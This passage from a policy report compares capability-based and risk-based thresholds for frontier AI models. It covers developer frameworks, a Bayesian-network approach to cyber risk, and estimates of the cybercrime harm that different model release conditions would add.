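- An early version of OpenAI's framework used a doubling of productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped it, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish.

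Applying a numerical threshold still takes judgement when measurements are uncertain. Before one series of biology trials, Anthropic chose a doubling of scores as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97, just below that threshold. The sample was small and the result had no confidence interval, so treating 1.97 very differently from 2.03 would be unwise. A numerical threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain results, such as requiring safeguards unless the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold.

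A threshold can also be precise without measuring the relevant risk. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on general capability, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity could give early warning that a model is more capable in general, but it doesn't measure which actors could cause which harms.

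### The case for judgement

Developers argue that measuring risk directly is less reliable than it seems. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds address what people care about, but considers them hard to apply because future risks are so uncertain. Capabilities are easier to measure than risks, and they are a better indicator of risk than the amount of computing used to train a model. The Forum also notes that cyber security changes quickly, so a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

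The Forum admits that because "significant" is undefined, developers must judge how much uplift is acceptable, which makes companies harder to compare. It suggests that developers try to agree on a definition. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in preserving its members' discretion, but the estimates from GovAI and SaferAI show that the uncertainty is real.

Relying on judgement can also let companies act earlier than a rule requiring proof would allow. Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 before they had firm evidence that either model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before confirming the Critical level.

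Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's judgement was careful or just convenient. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical when the science is uncertain, but they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Developers could keep their discretion and still publish the evidence behind each decision, the result that would have changed it, and the reasons for any change in the wording of their commitments.

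### Updating a threshold as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using *Bayesian networks* to set cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show how variables influence one another, with a probability for each state a variable can take. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of those connected to it.

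For phishing, the variables might include the quality of the messages, the attacker's skill and how often defences catch an attack. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance that a new model can write expert-level phishing messages. Phishing losses have a 30% chance of doubling within a year if it can, and a 5% chance if it can't. The overall chance of losses doubling is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 15%.

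The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-level models and 20% of other models pass. The chance that it is expert-level rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%, and the chance that losses double rises to about 24%. If the limit were 20%, the developer would have to act. If better email filters halved the 30% figure, the overall chance would fall to 12.5%, below the limit, with no change to the model.

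Assessors can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If losses doubled before anyone improved the filters, the chance that the model was expert-level would rise from 75% to about 95%. Changing one input at a time shows assessors which defence or capability matters most.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. They favour Bayesian networks over repeated random simulation partly because simulation usually needs historical data. This seems to overstate the difference, since Righetti and SaferAI both ran simulations with ranges that experts supplied. Both methods depend on expert judgement when data is missing, and someone would also have to keep a Bayesian network up to date.

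The network also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues treat as a decision for society. In the example, someone had to choose the 20% threshold to compare with the calculated 24%.

### Which releases stay below $1 billion

Anterola and colleagues chose a limit on added harm and asked which kinds of release would keep a model below it. They used the $1 billion figure in SB 53 as a rough guide and compared it with the harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview might add in a year.

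One calculation of the harm AI could add to cybercrime starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divides this among ten types of attack. For each type, it multiplies the estimated number of attempts AI would add by the share that would succeed and the cost of each success. For phishing and account theft, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, and that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the added attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

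Across all ten types, a public release adds $67.9 billion. This total is then adjusted for how easily attackers could use the model under other release conditions.

| Release condition | Added harm a year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public online access | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
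| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Online access for vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Only vetted access and internal use stay below $1 billion. To meet the limit, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. Anterola and colleagues treat this figure as a target for auditors to test and do not claim that any existing system achieves it.

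The result for vetted access depends on the paper's own assumptions about how well the checks work. Under these assumptions, vetting leaves the least skilled attackers with 0.1% of the exposure they would have under public access, compared with 9% for state-level attackers, who can more easily pose as legitimate users. If all attackers had four times the assumed exposure, the added harm would be about $1.3 billion, which is above the limit.

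The calculation also leaves out benefits to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing and basic malware, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. Even if better defences cancelled all of that 73%, a public release would still add about $18 billion in harm.

The estimate is also too low because it counts the extra attempts that AI makes possible but not any improvement in the attempts criminals would have made anyway. If AI made those existing attempts succeed as often as the extra ones in the six types of attack where it helps most, the estimate for a public release would rise by about $97 billion. The estimate for vetted access would rise to about $0.8 billion, which would exceed the limit if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year.

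The $1 billion limit also doesn't mark the point when a model's cyber abilities became unusually dangerous, because by the same method, a public model that never completed AISI's simulated attack would still add about $50 billion in harm a year, mostly through common attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed capability threshold by the first complete runs of the simulation rather than by the dollar estimate. They also acknowledge that they are comparing a year's total harm with a legal limit for one incident.

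### When capability and risk thresholds disagree

The two kinds of threshold give different answers when a model's ability is a poor guide to how much harm its use will cause.

| Situation | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A model can carry out advanced attacks, but only a few vetted people can use it | Crossed | May not be crossed |
| A model writes ordinary scams, but makes millions of them cheap | May not be crossed | May be crossed |
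| A developer releases the weights of a model it used to keep behind filters | Same result as before | Closer to being crossed, or crossed |
| Defenders repair the flaws a model can exploit | Same result until someone retests the model | Further from being crossed |

A capability threshold is useful early, before a developer knows who will use a model or how. Crossing it can trigger requirements for secure storage and testing, even when the model is only for internal use. A risk threshold is more useful for choosing between types of release, because it accounts for the number of users, their resources and the safeguards. A developer that used only capability thresholds might miss the harm from millions of cheap scams. If it relied on risk thresholds alone and underestimated how many people would misuse the model, it might act too late.

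Developers can use risk estimates to decide where to set capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each capability level with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, once a model could complete a simulated attack, its developer would have to show that safeguards kept attackers' access below 1.5%, or delay the release.

The evidence for such a rule doesn't yet exist in biology. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers every stage of an attack, that several organisations have validated, and that current models have yet to master. They suggest a threshold that would apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, with the uplift concentrated at the hardest stages. Nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this would need, so developers have to rely on capability thresholds and judgement.
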